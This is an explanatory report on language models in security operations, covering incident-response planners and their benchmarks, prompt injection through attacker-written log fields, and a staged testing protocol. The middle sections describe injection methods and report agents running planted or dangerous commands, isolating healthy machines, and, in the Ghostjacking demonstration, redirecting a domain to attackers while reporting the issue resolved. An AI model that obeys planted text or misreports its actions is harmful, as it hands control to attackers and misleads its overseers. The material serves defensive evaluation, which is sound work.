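| Preservation | responders have secured the forensic evidence |
| Eviction | the attackers have lost access and their code is gone |
| Hardening | the same attack would no longer work |
| Restoration | services are running and users have access again |

A response starts at (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and ends when all six values are 1. The recovery time T is the number of steps this takes:

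T = the smallest t > 0 for which the state at step t is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)

One action can complete several components of the response. During a flood of traffic, for example, a good filter both contains the attack and shuts the attackers out.

Hammar and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 68,000 pairs of instructions and answers. They made the first 500 by running attacks on a test network and choosing the correct answers by hand. Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 then wrote the rest, using those examples as a guide. Some answers give the next action and others give the current recovery state, so the model learns both to propose an action and to predict its effect.

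A program takes details such as vulnerability numbers from the logs, looks them up in an online threat database and adds the results to the model's prompt. A model whose training data ends in 2020 can then suggest the specific fix for a flaw from 2021, instead of only suggesting isolating the attacked machine.

### Choosing an action by predicted recovery time

The fine-tuned model doesn't simply carry out its first idea. At each step it proposes three candidate actions, and the planning program estimates how long recovery would take after each one:

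Q(s, a) ≈ 1 + Σ p(s′ | s, a, I) × J(s′)

Here s is the current state, a is the candidate action, and I is the information about the incident. The model supplies p, the probability that the action leads to state s′, and J(s′) is the expected number of steps from there to full recovery. The 1 counts the action itself. In practice, the program uses the model to simulate three responses for each candidate action, averages their lengths, and picks the action with the shortest average.

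Take the ransomware case with two candidates. The numbers are invented.

| | Action A: unplug the infected server and block the attackers' address | Action B: patch a flaw that the server doesn't have |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted state | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Further steps in three imagined responses | 5, 5, 6 | 6, 6, 7 |
| Predicted recovery time | 1 + 5.3 = 6.3 | 1 + 6.3 = 7.3 |

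The program picks A. But the model that proposed the actions also predicted their effects. If it misidentified the flaw that B patches as the attackers' entry point, it would predict that patching completes the hardening, and B could tie with A.

### What "reduced hallucination" means

A hallucination is usually a plausible but false statement by a language model. Hammar and colleagues use the word for something narrower. To them, an action is hallucinated if it leaves the expected remaining recovery time unchanged:

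J(s) − E[J(s′)] = 0

Action B meets this definition because it leaves 6.3 expected steps, the same as before. An action that increases the expected number of steps does not, because the difference is then negative. Isolating a healthy server could therefore fall outside the definition if it added work. The mathematical guarantee also relies on the assumption that every non-hallucinated action shortens the recovery, which rules out harmful actions.

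The guarantee has two parts. The first covers cases where at least one of the candidates is useful. The program then always picks a useful one, provided that it runs enough imagined responses for the averages to be accurate, that the true and predicted recovery times are finite, and that

δ > 2η × J_max × (J′_max + 1)

In this condition, δ is the smallest improvement that any useful action brings, and η is the largest total error in the model's predicted probabilities for the next state. J_max is the longest true recovery time, and J′_max is the longest predicted recovery time.

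This condition is very demanding. With an improvement of one step and recovery times of 13 steps, which is close to the average in the team's tests, η has to be below 1/364. If an action has only one possible outcome, the model could then predict the wrong state at most once in 728 tries, and this would have to hold for every state and action. In the team's measurements, hallucinations declined much more slowly with extra candidates than the theory implies, and Hammar and colleagues conclude that their system does not fully meet the conditions.

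The second part covers cases where all the candidates are hallucinated. If the model hallucinates with probability h, all N candidates are hallucinated with probability h^N. Checking L sampled actions gives an estimate of h, and the true rate exceeds that estimate by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2ε²L). Hammar and colleagues used 30 samples, which gives a margin of 28 percentage points at 99% confidence. If 9 of the 30 were hallucinated, h could be as high as 58%, and the chance that all three candidates are hallucinated could be up to 19%.

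Adding candidates makes h^N arbitrarily small, but only if h is the same for every incident. Suppose the model hallucinates 90% of the time in a third of incidents and never in the others. The average rate is still 30%, yet all three candidates fail in 24% of cases. With ten candidates, all of them fail in 12% of cases, whereas the formula gives less than 0.5%. The guarantee is therefore weakest for unfamiliar incidents, where a SOC would need it most.

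### The test incidents and the scores

Hammar and colleagues tested the system on 25 incidents from four public collections of recorded attacks, plus five false alarms. They compared each plan with a reference plan. In one ransomware incident, the reference plan has six actions:

1. Disconnect the infected server and block the attackers' address.
2. Look for other machines that contacted the same address.
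3. Copy the server's disk as evidence.
4. Wipe the server.
5. Replace its outdated version of Windows.
6. Restore the data from a backup.

Each action counts as one step, or two if it includes unnecessary work, so the best possible score here is 6. The next table gives average recovery times, with the last row calculated from the others.

| Test data | Fine-tuned model with planning | Gemini 2.5 | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
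|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-Malware-2014 | 14.22 | 19.51 | 18.42 | 14.39 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 12.78 | 13.08 | 12.71 | 13.34 |
| AIT-IDS-V2-2022 | 14.41 | 15.53 | 19.09 | 19.19 |
| CSLE-IDS-2024 | 12.41 | 16.71 | 18.90 | 21.42 |
| All four | 13.46 | 16.21 | 17.28 | 17.09 |
| Without CSLE-IDS-2024 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 15.6 |

The paper's headline figure is a recovery time up to 22% shorter than that of frontier models, the most capable general models at the time. The 22% is relative to o3, the slowest of the three. Compared with Gemini 2.5, the next best model, the recovery time is 17% shorter.

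The lead is largest on CSLE-IDS-2024, a dataset that Hammar helped create. Its attacks include exploits of two well-known flaws, Shellshock and SambaCry, and the team also ran both exploits to produce training examples. Without that dataset, the lead over the best rival shrinks to 12%, and on two of the other three datasets a rival performs almost as well.

Without the planning step, the fine-tuned model's average rose to 20.87, worse than all three frontier models. Without fine-tuning the average was 25.68, and without the database lookups it was 14.68. Hammar and colleagues do not report how the frontier models would do with the same planning step, so a SOC can't tell from these results whether it needs a specially trained model.

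Part of the benefit of fine-tuning may be stylistic. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) report in the published version that fine-tuning raised the share of actions that matched the correct answer from 16% to 89% on held-out examples. But the model already chose the right type of action almost as often before fine-tuning as after it (F1 of 0.93 against 0.97). They attribute most of the gain to the model adopting the style of the training answers. A test that compares plans with reference plans may reward this style.

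The paper's other two measures are hard to interpret. The percentage of ineffective actions is always about 5 less than the recovery time, so it looks like a count. If so, about 8 of the system's 13 steps were ineffective. The system's failure rate averages 3.0%, compared with 3.3% to 4.5% for the frontier models, but it is 0.44% on CSLE-IDS-2024. Five runs of all 30 incidents produce 150 plans, so a single failure would be 0.67%. The percentages must come from many more runs or measure something else.

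There is also no separate score for the five false alarms. That score would show how often the system disrupts healthy machines.

### Steps are not hours

The 2025 paper counts every action as one or two steps, whether it takes a minute or a day. The published version allows each action its own duration and lets the six components take values between 0 and 1, for partial progress. Hammar and colleagues give an example with four actions:

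| Action | Time |
|---|---|
| Assess and contain | 1 minute |
| Preserve evidence | 120 minutes |
| Evict and harden | 25 minutes |
| Restore | 5 minutes |
| Total | 151 minutes |

Adding three unnecessary one-minute commands, which the tests would count as two steps each, would raise the number of steps from 4 to 10 but the time only from 151 to 154 minutes. Not copying the evidence would save two hours, so the recovery state needs a component for preserving evidence.

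The published tests still measure recovery time in steps, because real durations differ between organisations. That is a fair reason, but it means a 17% reduction in recovery time is a poor guide to how many hours a SOC would save.

### Who decides that a step worked

In this method, the language model judges its own actions while it plans. The score comes from comparing the finished plan with a reference plan, but Hammar and colleagues don't explain whether a person or a program made that comparison. The test never runs a command, so a firewall rule with the wrong address can look like a correct step even though it would leave the attack running.

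A follow-up by the same three researchers brings in an outside check. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, broaden the definition of a hallucinated action to include any that fails to shorten the expected remaining time. Shutting down an unrelated component now counts. Their program also holds back when the candidates disagree. It measures agreement as

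λ = exp(−β × the variance of the predicted remaining times)

where β is a constant. If λ is at or below a threshold, the program tests the most promising action on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the affected system, or asks an expert. It then gives the result to the model, which proposes new actions. In tests on four public datasets, recovery times were up to 30% shorter than those of frontier models.

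The agreement formula uses only the predicted times. Suppose one candidate action shuts a server down and another keeps it running to capture its memory. If the model predicts five more steps after each, λ is 1, which means full agreement, even though the actions contradict each other. If it predicts four steps after one and six after the other, λ falls to 0.37 with β = 1.

Hammar and colleagues also prove that a suitable threshold lets through at most a chosen share κ of the cases in which the program would pick a hallucinated action. The proof requires past examples of such cases from the same distribution as new ones, a condition that is doubtful when attackers change their methods. Like a false positive rate, κ is a share of the bad cases, so the share of executed actions that are hallucinated can be higher. Suppose half of 1,000 decisions would be hallucinated, κ is 5%, and the threshold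 passes 20% of the good decisions. Then 25 hallucinated actions and 100 good ones are executed, so one executed action in five is hallucinated.

A benchmark can also avoid relying on a single reference plan by defining in advance which actions are acceptable. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026) does this for faults in software made of many small services. An answer is valid only if both the operation and its target are allowed for that incident, so an answer that restarts the wrong service is invalid. The benchmark also includes live replay on a test cluster. Its incidents are faults, so none involves an attacker trying to stay in the system.

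### Plans carried out on a replica network

*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) ran response plans on a replica of a small network with five servers. In three scenarios, attackers compromised three, four or all five servers through weaknesses such as weak passwords and Shellshock. The researchers ran each method 50 times.

In the paper's own method, a program simulates how the attack could spread and decides which server to recover next. A fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter language model then proposes commands for that server, and the system tries them on the replica and rejects any that don't run.

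| Method | Runs that ended in full recovery |
|---|---|
| New method, with rehearsal on the replica | about 90% |
| Frontier models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Opus 4.8) | below 75% |
| The 2025 method of Hammar and colleagues, and IRCopilot, another response agent | 50–65% |

The 2025 method had a failure rate of 3% in its original test, but it failed in 35% to 50% of runs in the test by Gao and colleagues. The incidents differ, and it is unclear what the 3% measures, but a gap this wide suggests that many plans that look right do not work when someone runs them. The method also seems to have lost its lead over frontier models, though the models in this test were newer than the ones it had beaten. Gao and colleagues report that their own method improved the recovery rate by 33.6% over the frontier models. If that is a relative gain, the frontier models averaged about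 67%, slightly above the 2025 method.

The 90% figure is weaker evidence for the new method than it appears. The method rehearses its commands on the same replica that the researchers use for the final test, whereas a SOC's replica would differ from its real network in unnoticed ways. The researchers credit rehearsal for the higher recovery rates, but they report no test in which a frontier model could rehearse too. The 150 runs also cover only three scenarios, so they show how reliably the method handles those three attacks and are much weaker evidence than 150 different incidents would be.

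The reported time savings are also incomplete, because they exclude the time spent on planning, waiting for the language model to answer and rehearsal. The new method's commands took 15.1% less time to run than those of the frontier models, but during a ransomware attack, a few minutes of planning could outweigh that saving. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) uses a more informative measure, which reports planning time separately and includes the time to reset the replica. It counts a run as successful only if the plan completes all six stages and its commands pass validation on the replica.

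Gao and colleagues also had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compare 150 proposed actions with the correct ones, and it accepted 128 of them (85.3%). If a plan needed six such actions in a row and the errors were independent, only 39% of plans would be free of errors. Rehearsal, which catches some failures before they count, probably explains much of the difference between 39% and 90%. But Codex's judgments also come from a language model, and the researchers don't report how often a human expert would agree with them.

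Incident responders did not grade the plans in any of these tests. Hammar and colleagues leave trials in a working security operations center to future work because these would involve sensitive data that other researchers could not use to check the results. They also advise human oversight for critical decisions.

The harm that a plan does to healthy machines is still largely unmeasured. In the scenario with three compromised servers, the model of Gao and colleagues gave each of the two healthy servers only a 58% chance of being safe. A planner that relies on this estimate might well take a healthy server offline to clean it. The reported results would reflect this mistake only as a longer recovery time and would not measure the disruption to people who needed the server.

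## How attackers can influence a model that reads their logs

Language models that investigate alerts or plan responses rely on logs, and attackers can write part of what those logs contain. A web server records the address a visitor requests, and a login service records the user name someone types. An attacker can put instructions in either field without having an account. If a language model later reads the entry, the instructions may change what the model does. Researchers call this prompt injection.

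A language model receives the developer's instructions, the analyst's question and the log entries as one sequence of tokens. Training makes the model more likely to follow some parts as instructions and only analyse others, but nothing in the software enforces the boundary, so it may follow instructions that an attacker has placed in a log entry. A flow classifier, such as one built with XGBoost, does not have this weakness, because it receives a row of numbers and returns a label, and no number in the row can change its task. Attackers can still evade it by altering their traffic.

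### Effects on verdicts, summaries and advice

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured the effect on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in the role of a SOC analyst. For each test they generated 200 log entries, 120 of them malicious, and added planted text to every malicious one. The model did one of three tasks, and each had its own definition of a successful attack:

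- **Classification:** the model labels a malicious entry benign.
- **Summary:** the model leaves out the attack, plays it down or accepts the planted instruction.
- **Remediation advice:** the model recommends doing nothing or discourages escalation.

The researchers tried four kinds of text: blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions, false claims of authority, imitations of the log's own structure, and commands disguised as encoded data. They also compared four levels of defence. With no defence, the program gives the model the log entry and a short description of the model's role. With labelled fields, the program marks where each field begins and ends and tells the model that the contents are untrusted. The keyword filter keeps the labelled fields and removes phrases that look like instructions. Restricted output keeps the labelled fields but not the filter, and limits the model's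 answer to a fixed set of labels or prewritten sentences.

The last three columns give the success rate of whichever kind of text worked best on that task.

| Defence | Average, all kinds and tasks | Classification | Summary | Remediation advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Labelled fields | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Labelled fields and keyword filter | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
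| Labelled fields and restricted output | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The average attack success rate of 11.8% under the strongest defence includes two kinds of attack text that almost never worked. An attacker who practised on the same model would drop those and succeed 20% to 38% of the time, depending on the task. Against such an attacker, the keyword filter does about as well as restricted output. Pandey and Bhujang did not test the two defences together, which would be the obvious next step.

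In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, blunt commands in the logs never changed a classification in 480 attempts, though they distorted up to 15% of summaries. A simulator they had built from the findings of earlier studies predicted that such commands would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended classifier. Their results will probably go out of date quickly, as results in this field do.

Restricting the output doesn't help much because the model has already read the planted text. If that text has led it to mistake the entry for routine traffic, it picks the benign option from the list. False claims of authority succeeded in 15% of classifications with labelled fields alone and in 33% with restricted output. Pandey and Bhujang think a forced choice pushes more doubtful cases towards benign. But they describe the restriction as a step after the model answers, so the increase may instead come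 from how their program turned unclear answers into labels.

Summaries were the most vulnerable to planted text because they can mislead without stating anything false. When the text imitated the log's structure, 96% of undefended summaries omitted or softened the attack. None explicitly called the entry benign, so a monitoring program that looks for wrong labels would have missed them all.

Pandey and Bhujang recommend human review, but a wrong verdict from the model can also mislead the reviewer. If planted text fooled the model a third of the time, and reviewers followed its verdicts as often as the analysts in Bono's phishing trial did, the reviewers would miss about 23% of attacks, compared with 17% for analysts who worked without the model.

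The study is limited to one small, older model and synthetic logs, and its attackers never see a result and try again. Hiding a whole attack is harder than hiding one entry. If an attack leaves ten entries and the model independently mislabels each one as benign 33% of the time, the chance that it mislabels all ten is about 1 in 65,000. This protection disappears if the model reads all ten together, because one planted text could then affect how it reads the rest.

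Other tests have found higher success rates. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contained planted text. The attacks aimed to conceal activity, cause false alarms, extract information or take over the output, and they succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. A variant designed to get past filters that check one entry at a time succeeded 76.4% of the time. When input filtering, a stronger prompt and output checks were used together, attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time.

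### Agents that can act

An attacker who wants an agent to take a particular action needs only one attempt to work. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of fourteen attempts succeeds is slightly better than even.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models as incident response agents that could isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts. Each model handled 40 simulated incidents, all of which contained planted text. Crude commands in that text affected the agents' actions in 0% to 7% of cases, and text written to fit the incident did so in 15% to 25%. These rates may be somewhat too high, because Barnes counted any tool call that contained a name found only in the planted text. An agent that searched the logs for a suspicious domain from that text would therefore count as compromised.

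Barnes also measured harm to healthy systems, which most tests of response plans leave out. GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong containment action in 33 of its 40 incidents, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most cautious of the four models, did so in 18. The planted text can explain only part of this, because GPT-5.2's rates for the three kinds of planted text add up to 32%. In at least half of its incidents, it therefore took a wrong action without copying anything from that text.

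The choice of model makes a large difference. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models on debugging cloud systems, with tools to read logs and run commands. The test program intercepted the commands, so they did no damage. It ran each model five times on each of 32 planted texts.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran the planted command when told not to make fixes |
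|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a command planted in the logs, but it ran dangerous commands of its own in 31 of 160 trials. It ran none in 50 trials on harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it. It flagged the text as suspicious in 72% of the trials, which suggests that noticing an attack doesn't guarantee a safe response. Llama 3.3 70B ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials on harmless logs, so it is a risk even without an attacker.

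Shah ran the same texts through commercial filters meant to detect prompt injection. Microsoft's filter caught 1 of 32 and Google's caught none, while Amazon's does not inspect what an agent's tools return. The filters did catch the texts when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log format.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, attacked agents that diagnose faults in IT systems. Their planted text offered a false but plausible diagnosis instead of a command. In 180 trials with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the agents proposed the attacker's chosen fix 90% of the time. Standard planted commands never succeeded, and the agents identified more than half of them as malicious. Pasquini and colleagues expect the method to carry over to AI-driven SOCs.

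At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2026, the start-up Tenet Security demonstrated an attack that works even when the firewall blocks the attackers' request. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the firewall logged the blocked request, and an analyst asked the coding agent Claude Code to review the event. The agent then redirected the organisation's web domain to the attackers and reported the problem as resolved. The attack worked in 9 of 10 tries, but with so few tries the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Tenet also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells protection for AI agents.

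### Fixed and adaptive tests

All the success rates above for text planted in logs come from tests that used texts or methods the researchers had chosen in advance. These tests measure the average success of a given set of texts. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defended model responds, revises the text and tries again. The test therefore measures the success of the best text the attacker can find within a budget, which is never lower than the average and often much higher.

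Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported near-zero attack success rates, but most of the new attacks succeeded over 90% of the time. Against two defences that rely on the wording of the prompt, attack success rose from about 1% in a fixed test to above 95%. One of these two marks which text to trust, much like Pandey and Bhujang's labelled fields, so a persistent attacker could probably get past those labels too.

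The size of the gap varies. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the attack success rate averaged across defences rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On a small Llama model the gap was 11.5 points. Newer models can also be vulnerable. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash had a resistance score of 1% when Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker.

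An adaptive test that fails to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence works unless the attacker was strong. In *RAISED* (2026), which presents a new defence, an automated attacker made no progress against most of the defended models because it never had a first success to learn from. The paper does not count this result as evidence of robustness.

For a SOC, success rates for adaptive attacks are closer to a worst case than a forecast, because attackers rarely see how the model classified their traffic. But they can practice on a copy of the same model or buy the same product, and they learn something whenever their address is blocked.

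### Planted text in real malware

Attackers have begun to try this outside the laboratory, though the documented cases involve text in malicious files rather than logs. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware prototype with a planted command that failed against some models. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a working Mac backdoor that the company links to North Korea with high confidence. The backdoor contains 38 fake system messages meant to make an AI triage tool abandon its analysis. Zscaler dates a similar attempt in malicious Python packages to 8 June 2026. None of these reports shows that the text fooled a tool defenders were using.

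Making a model give up is a realistic aim, because GPT-5 refused some SIABench incidents even without such text. Schneier (2026) notes in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* that conventional detection rules still work on these files. The main risk is therefore to triage that consults a language model first. Attacks through logs seem to exist only as demonstrations so far, but they would be harder to notice because a successful one leaves a closed alert.

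### Responses from vendors and researchers

Vendors have mostly not treated planted text as a bug they can fix. Google told Shah that bypasses of its AI safety filters fall outside its reward programme, however serious. Tenet reported its attacks to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry, whose products carried the planted text. SC Media describes the problem as part of the design, with no single bug to patch. Callahan reports in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* that Sentry declined to fix the root cause. Tenet also found a separate flaw in Anthropic's desktop application, which Anthropic did patch.

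Researchers mostly recommend limiting what a fooled model can do. Shah advises giving agents read-only tools where possible, requiring a person to approve changes, and having an ordinary program check each command. Some evidence supports checks outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, while a program that checked the output before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

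That check was easy to write because the secrets to look for were known in advance. A program can likewise block an agent from isolating a server on a protected list, but it cannot detect a wrong "benign" verdict. Closing an alert is also an action, and in a SOC it may be the one an attacker wants most. Even for checks on actions, it was still unknown how well they would hold up under strong adaptive tests when *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposed a protocol for such tests.

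Pasquini and colleagues remove the attacker's text before the model sees it. Their program finds the fields that outsiders can write and replaces each value with a placeholder, using the same placeholder whenever the value recurs. This defense stopped all of the researchers' attacks and did not noticeably reduce the agents' ability to diagnose faults. It fails if the defenders overlook a field or if the attacker can reach the agent some other way.

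The method suits fault diagnosis better than security work, where the attacker's text is often the evidence. With placeholders, an agent could detect that one address requested 900 different folders in two minutes, but not that a web request contained a database command, which is how an analyst recognises SQL injection. A SOC could let conventional rules inspect the raw text and pass only their findings to the model, but the model would then miss whatever the rules miss.

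## What tests would justify trusting such a system

The published tests each leave out something a SOC would face, such as a second network, attackers who adapt, or the effect of the system's verdict on analysts. Six tests would fill most of these gaps. If a SOC runs them in order of expense, starting with the cheapest, it can reject a weak system before staging an attack on a live network.

### Six tests, from cheap to expensive

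A SOC should write down what counts as failure before each test, because a poor result is easy to explain away afterwards.

| Test | What goes in | What the SOC measures | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Later attack runs | Earlier runs for training or prompt tuning, whole later runs for the test | Recall for each attack type, false positive rate | Almost no recall on an attack type that matters, or more false alarms than analysts can read |
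| 2. Simple baselines | The same data, given to a hand-written rule and a tree-based model | Attacks found when every system flags the same number of items a day | The language model finds no more attacks than the better baseline |
| 3. Second network | Labelled data from a network that played no part in development | The same as in test 1, with all settings unchanged | The same as in test 1 |
| 4. Adaptive attackers | Testers who see the verdicts and rewrite their traffic or planted text | Attempts needed to get an attack dismissed | The testers succeed within the agreed budget |
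| 5. Repeated runs | The same alerts, several times | Share of attacks dismissed in at least one run | More such dismissals than the SOC accepts |
| 6. Silent operation | Live alerts with staged attacks among them | Attacks missed by the system and by the analysts, false escalations | More misses than the agreed limit |

Two published checklists cover parts of this sequence. Campos recommends splitting data by attack run or by time, reporting recall for each class and the number of runs, and testing on a second dataset. If a dataset does not record which flows belong together, Campos would drop it rather than weaken the test. Roy and Minu ask researchers to hold out whole recordings, remove machine addresses and timestamps, repeat each experiment with several random seeds, and report recall for each attack. Test 1 also applies to LLM agents, because developers can fit a prompt to one attack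 much as they fit a model to it.

The baselines in test 2 have to flag the same number of items as the language model. Otherwise, the comparison mixes how well each system identifies threats with how many alarms it raises. Test 2 also matters for agents, because a filter made of two detection rules outscored the best agent on ALERT-BENCH.

As a control for Test 4, the testers should first fool an unprotected version of the system. Otherwise, their failure to fool the protected version may only mean that they are weak attackers.

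Test 5 is needed because an average can hide a run that failed badly. When Roy and Minu added timestamps to the data, their neural network found 72.5% of denial-of-service flows on average over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 47.6 points. This mean and standard deviation are possible only if two runs found nearly all the flows and the third found about 18%. Bianco measures this risk as the median score minus the lowest score, which suits a SOC better than a standard deviation because unexpectedly good runs raise the standard deviation but do no harm.

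### How many attacks a test needs

Suppose a system misses a share m of all attacks. The chance that it catches n independent attacks in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n

If a system catches all n attacks in a test, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A perfect score on 300 attacks therefore supports a miss rate below 1%. Catching two attacks out of two supports only a recall of at least 22%, because 0.22² is about 0.05.

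Every miss makes the required test longer:

| Misses in the test | Attacks needed to show a miss rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

Many published results come from tests too small to support strong claims. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a triage agent with perfect precision and recall on six invented alerts. The rule-based baseline had a recall of 0.75, so four of the six must have been attacks. Catching all four supports a recall of at least 47%, and the agent's whole advantage over the baseline was one alert. In an alert test by Jajodia and colleagues, GPT-5 caught 48 of 50 attacks in one dataset and 4 of 5 in the other. The first result supports a recall of at least 88%, the second only 34%.

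A test that allows no misses also rejects many good systems. A system with a true miss rate of 0.5% would get through 299 attacks without a miss only 22% of the time. The SOC should therefore fix the number of attacks and the number of permitted misses before it starts. If it keeps adding attacks until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The bound also applies only to the mixture of attacks in the test. If 300 attacks cover ten types equally, a perfect score still allows a miss rate of nearly 10% on any one type.

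### Why thousands of flows can count as one attack

The formula assumes that each attack is a separate trial, and flows from one password-guessing run are not. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

N is the number of flows, k is the number of flows in each run, and ρ is the correlation between results within a run. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the model always gets a run entirely right or entirely wrong. With 30 runs of 1,000 flows each, the 30,000 flows count as 30 independent trials if ρ is 1, about 60 if ρ is 0.5, and only about 300 even if ρ is 0.1.

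By Campos's count, the 556,556 attack flows in CIC-IDS2017 come from 14 attack runs. If the flows were independent, a system that detected all of them would have shown a miss rate below 0.0005%. Because there were only 14 runs, the same result would support only a miss rate below 19% on new runs.

Alert counts can also overstate how many different attacks a test covers. Tsegai and colleagues' ALERT-BENCH has 225 attack alerts, but 220 of them came from two scans. The 475 attack cases in *SIR-Bench* are variations on at most 129 patterns. Running a test on 60 attacks five times measures consistency, but it still covers only 60 attacks.

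### Running silently beside analysts

In silent operation, the system records a verdict on every live alert, but the analysts cannot see the verdicts and work as usual. Meanwhile, a red team (testers who act as attackers) stages attacks on the same network without telling the analysts when or where. Afterward, the SOC can compare how the system and the analysts handled each staged attack. When they disagree on an ordinary alert, a reviewer who does not know which verdict is whose should decide, because analysts make mistakes too.

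Staged attacks would still be needed, because analysts would have to check a very large sample of dismissed alerts to show that missed attacks are rare. A SOC that gets 4,330 alerts a day could review 300 dismissals, find no attack, and conclude only that attacks make up less than 1% of dismissals, which could still mean around 40 missed attacks a day. To show that fewer than one dismissal in 10,000 is a missed attack, analysts would have to review 30,000 without finding one, which takes 2,500 hours at five minutes each. Live alerts are much better for measuring false escalations, since nearly all of them are harmless.

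The staged attacks should vary in tools, targets and source addresses. If they all come from one testing machine, the system can identify them by that machine's address. Somebody outside the SOC also needs the schedule, so that responders don't shut down a real service because of a test.

CISA already tests human defenders in this way. Its red teams took over the central account system at two organisations, and only one SOC detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). The analysts' results therefore matter as much as the system's. A system that misses 5% of attacks would be a poor replacement for a team that misses 2%, but a large improvement for a team that never opens most of its alerts.

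Running the system silently cannot show how analysts behave once they see its verdicts, and in Bono's phishing trial the verdicts swayed them. A SOC that plans to display verdicts therefore needs another trial in which some staged attacks carry a deliberately wrong "benign" verdict.

### How much evidence each kind of authority needs

| What the system may do | What an error causes | Who notices | Evidence needed |
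|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise alerts | An analyst overlooks a detail | An analyst who reads the original alert | Tests 4 and 5, and a comparison of summaries with the original alerts |
| Rank alerts | An attack ends up low in the queue | Nobody, if the team never gets that far | Tests 1 to 5, with recall measured on the alerts the team has time to read |
| Dismiss alerts | An attack continues | Usually nobody | All six tests, with enough staged attacks for the miss rate the SOC accepts |
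| Isolate machines | People lose a service they need | The people affected, at once | All six tests, and a count of healthy machines the system would have isolated |

Analysts seem to start with uses that give the model little authority. Ndichu and colleagues describe a ten-month field study in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4, most often to understand a command. A wrong explanation can still mislead, but the analyst can see the command and makes the decision.

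Unless a team reads its whole alert queue, trusting a system to rank alerts takes nearly as much evidence as trusting it to dismiss them, because a team that reads 37% of its alerts in effect dismisses the rest.

Letting a system dismiss alerts requires the most evidence about missed attacks, because wrong dismissals produce no feedback. A system that closes alerts about real attacks looks efficient until somebody discovers a break-in by other means. *Faster Isn't the Same as Right* (Vuksan, 2026) uses the breach of 3CX, a maker of business phone software, as an example. In 2023, attackers hid malware in a genuine update of the software, and some customers at first took the resulting alerts for false positives. An agent that gives weight to a trusted vendor's signature could make the same mistake.

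Attackers may deliberately provoke an automatic isolation to take a service offline. Campos suggests that a detector specialised in one attack type could trigger a matching countermeasure, such as limiting traffic during a flood. But the best such detector for distributed floods on CIC-IDS2018 had a precision of 50.3%, so about half of the flows it would have restricted were not part of one. Distributed floods made up over a quarter of all flows in that dataset, so precision would be far lower on an ordinary network.

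Silent operation can establish an upper limit on the rate of wrongful isolations fairly quickly, because the 3/n rule also works for time. If the system would not have isolated any healthy machines in three months, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one a month.

### Testing again after a change

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested, on the network as it was then. Vendors replace hosted models and edit prompts, and SOCs add detection rules, log sources and cloud services. Any of these changes is a reason to test again, so a SOC should ask its vendor for notice of model updates.

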